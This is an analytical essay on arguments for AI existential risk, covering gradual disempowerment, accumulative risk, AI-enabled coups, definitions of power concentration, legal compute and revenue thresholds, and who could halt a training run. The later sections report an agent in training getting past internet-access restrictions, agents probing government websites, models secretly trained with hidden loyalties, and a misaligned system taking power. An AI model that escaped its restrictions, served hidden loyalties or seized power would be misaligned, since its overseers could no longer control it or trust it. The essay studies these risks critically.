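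A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI did their jobs too, citizens would lose the protection that such refusals provide.

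In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions because the institutions depend on them. But dependence has often failed to protect workers. Slaveholders in the American South depended on slaves for much of their wealth and used violence to stop them from leaving. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work, which usually takes legal rights or organisation. Large oil revenues also haven't stopped Norway from being a strong democracy, presumably because its institutions were well established before it found the oil. So the third step describes a real tendency, but how much people would lose depends on the rights they start with.

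The argument requires AI that outcompetes people at almost all the work that matters to institutions. This is a demanding condition, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, and no single system has to excel at strategy. The AI also doesn't need goals of its own. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests even if each system did what its operators asked.

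In this argument, AI capability leads to a change in power through ordinary economic decisions, as employers and officials choose the cheaper or better worker. Nobody may gain the power that people lose. Lazar holds that only agents exercise power, and an economy isn't an agent. If he is right, people could lose much of their power to act without coming under anyone's power.

### Growing richer and losing control

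Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, for illustration, that people's income grows by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy, including the part that serves only AI systems, grows by 10 per cent. If people receive all the income at the start, after 30 years they will be about 1.8 times as rich, but the economy will be about 17 times as large and their share of its income will have fallen to about a tenth.

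Relative disempowerment could also make people poorer in some ways. If the price of land rose in line with the economy, a plot that once cost five years' income would cost about 48 years' income. Entertainment might be almost free while housing and food became unaffordable. Competition for scarce resources can therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, without violence or hostility towards people.

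A government could interrupt this process by reserving land for people or paying them an income from taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and would be protected only by its goodwill or by constitutional limits that it might remove. This is a serious objection to relying on payments alone. But many pensioners do no paid work and still have considerable political influence, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old.

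Kulveit and colleagues therefore do argue for the step to existential catastrophe, though unevenly. Relative disempowerment counts as a catastrophe only if losing control over most of the future is terrible even for people who live comfortably. They assert this as a judgement about human potential, and somebody content with a prosperous Earth might reject it. Absolute disempowerment would be terrible on almost any view, but it must also be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. To argue that it would be permanent, they rely largely on the idea that AI-run security forces could predict and stop protests before they began. Surveillance already makes protest harder in some countries, but this is weak evidence that no population anywhere would ever regain its influence.

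### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of treating people as "relatively static onlookers". He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He expects AI to divide society between people who depend on it for their living and people who have lost their work or independence because of it.

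Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. The revolts make conflict over AI seem likely, but they aren't evidence that the resisters would win. He also mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in film and television. The studios still needed writers, so the strike cost them money. Kulveit and colleagues could accept both examples, since they claim that people will lose this leverage once AI can replace them.

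The timing of resistance therefore matters. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. If this upheaval came early, people would resist while employers and governments still needed them. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that expectations could also make people easier to replace, because firms and students may stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to acquire.

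Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who hold out. Their argument is more convincing for companies than for countries, because a company that loses its customers goes bankrupt, whereas a country with farmland and nuclear weapons can remain poor and independent for a long time.

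### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust in information, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it hard for governments to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

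Most of this requires less capability than a takeover would, though eliminating so many jobs would take very capable AI. The systems don't need goals of their own, because companies, criminals and governments decide what to use them for. No single system needs much power either, because the harm comes from many systems acting on interdependent societies.

How much damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience and AI causes 8 points of damage a year. If the society also repairs a tenth of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 80 points. That leaves 20 points of resilience, so a shock of 30 points would make the society collapse. If it repaired a fifth of the damage each year, the total would level off at 40 points, and the society would survive the same shock.

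Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that limits a crisis. But she gives little reason to think that damage would outpace repair over several decades, which would give governments time to change the law and companies time to replace faulty systems.

She does answer the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again by 2021 and the same connections that spread the disease also helped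 distribute vaccines.

Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk includes an unrecoverable collapse, so any event that fits the definition is an existential catastrophe. But she gives little support for the claim that the social breakdown she describes, with unequal wealth, surveillance and blackouts, would lead to such an event. The scenario could lead to one if it included a weapon capable of killing nearly everyone, and she mentions engineered pathogens. AI's social effects would then be close to what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call a risk factor.

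*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues under "gradual loss of control", which it classifies as an unintentional risk involving many agents. But Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes visibly more fragile until a shock destroys it, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one that could be orderly and increasingly rich as people lost control of it. A government that watched only for signs of instability might miss the second danger.

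### Coups that need few people

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technical experts and obeyed only a few people, those people could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

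They describe several ways a coup could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him, then wait until the government and army rely on it. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable models and use them to plan the coup, design weapons and break into computers.

A coup of this kind requires AI that can match or exceed human experts at such tasks, and probably robots or drones if the plotters have to hold territory. The AI needs no goals of its own, and the plan works best if it reliably does what its operators want. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover but also make a coup easier, unless developers also train their models to refuse to help with one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping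 with coups, checks for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best models.

A head of state already has authority, money and an army, so this argument doesn't have to explain how an AI would get them, which is a large gap in the case for AI takeover. But it still assumes that the plotters could keep control of the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* doubted this, because plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The reader argued that this would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, but also acknowledged that if an AI took over a country and handed power back to the plotters, this would be evidence that its developers had aligned it.

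A coup in one country, however brutal the new regime, would become an existential catastrophe only if the regime came to dominate the rest of the world or spread across it, and then locked in its rule. Anyone who argues that a coup could lead to the permanent loss of humanity's potential has to explain how a regime could do both.

### Defining extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs try to fill this gap. Their definition requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the resulting order be impossible to meaningfully contest or reverse. This last condition, entrenchment, separates extreme concentration from ordinary dictatorship or monopoly.

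They suggest several reasons why such an order might last, besides the ruler's independence from officials and workers. Foreign rivals might never catch up with a country whose lead in AI kept growing. AI systems could also preserve a ruler's values after his death, and a society might be unable to function without the systems that kept it under control. These reasons are plausible, but most depend on the AI staying loyal and working properly for decades.

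The definition leaves unclear whether an actor must use its power or only have it. The wording requires "sufficient power" to disempower people, but Stead and Hobbs explain that the actor also has to use that power. A company that could cut off every hospital and bank in the world but never does so might meet the definition as worded, but not as they explain it. Sparrow would say that the company already dominates people.

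Other writing from 2026 uses "extreme power concentration" more loosely, for states that no longer have to answer to their citizens because of AI. That would include a single country ruled by a large party elite. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires a small number of rulers to disempower most people, and they mean most people worldwide. North Korea's ruler doesn't meet it, because his enormous power covers only about 26 million people.

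Lazar instead treats concentration of power as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people an agent has power over, how strongly it can affect them, and how much of their lives it can affect. A social network may have a little power over billions of people, while a dictator has a great deal over millions. This approach is more useful for comparing actual cases, but it gives no threshold at which concentration becomes an existential threat.

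Gradual disempowerment might not count as concentration of power under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires an actor to acquire power. People could instead lose their influence to markets and automated offices that nobody controls. A law against monopolies or coups might therefore do nothing to prevent it.

### What the law measures

Lawmakers can't measure social power directly, so they use proxies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An AI chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need almost 800 years for this, but 10,000 of them would need about a month. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The number of business users is among the factors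 the Commission considers, so the Act partly accounts for reach as well as capability.

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) also uses the developer's revenue as a criterion. California's SB 53 (2025) combines the two proxies, training compute and revenue. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes extra duties on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

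| Proxy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive models, even before anyone has used them | Cheaper models that are just as capable, extra compute used after training, and simple algorithms with huge audiences |
| Developer's revenue | Established companies that can afford to comply and may have political influence | Start-ups with rich investors but no sales, government laboratories, and widely used free models |
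| Number of users | Systems that many people may depend on | A system that serves only a general or a company's own managers |

Better training methods weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took only 5 × 10^24, which would no longer meet the presumption. Revenue thresholds have the opposite problem, because a company's revenue can grow without its models becoming more dangerous.

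These proxies fit some of the arguments better than others. Compute is a reasonable first filter for takeover, which requires very capable systems. It is less suited to gradual disempowerment, which depends on how many employers and officials hand over their work to AI. A developer's compute and revenue don't show those decisions individually. Kasirzadeh's scenario could involve many systems below every threshold. The EU Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and these systems might be the most useful ones for a coup.

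### Who could stop a training run

Events in 2026 are a partial test of who has power over AI developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put a two-week pause on training aimed at deploying its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

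According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would make a further pause, covering all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

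OpenAI had the authority and the practical ability to stop its own training, and it decided when each pause began and what would have to change before training resumed. Outsiders may have influenced these decisions, since the company faced public criticism and political pressure. To measure that influence as Dahl does, we would need to know how likely OpenAI was to pause without the criticism and pressure, and nobody outside the company knows that.

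A company that has the authority to stop a training run may not use that authority if it fears losing to its rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would still have the authority to stop a run, but under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

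On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who found a dangerous training run could warn the company or perhaps the public, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to stop the run.

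A board can have that power formally and still be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had no formal right to choose the chief executive, but the company couldn't continue without them. They could probably have stopped a training run by making the same threat. The board and the chief executive would have less reason to listen to employees if AI systems took over most of their work.

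Suppliers might also be able to stop a run. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A cloud company could cut off a customer's servers within minutes. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips but couldn't easily disable those already in use. However, these companies earn a great deal from AI developers and would lose business by stopping them. A cloud company would also have less power over a developer with its own data centres.

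Governments have courts and police, and can change the law if their existing powers are too weak. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, with fines for companies that don't comply. This wouldn't necessarily stop a training run in Texas. The American government is better placed to stop one, because most of the leading developers are on its territory. But in late September, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".
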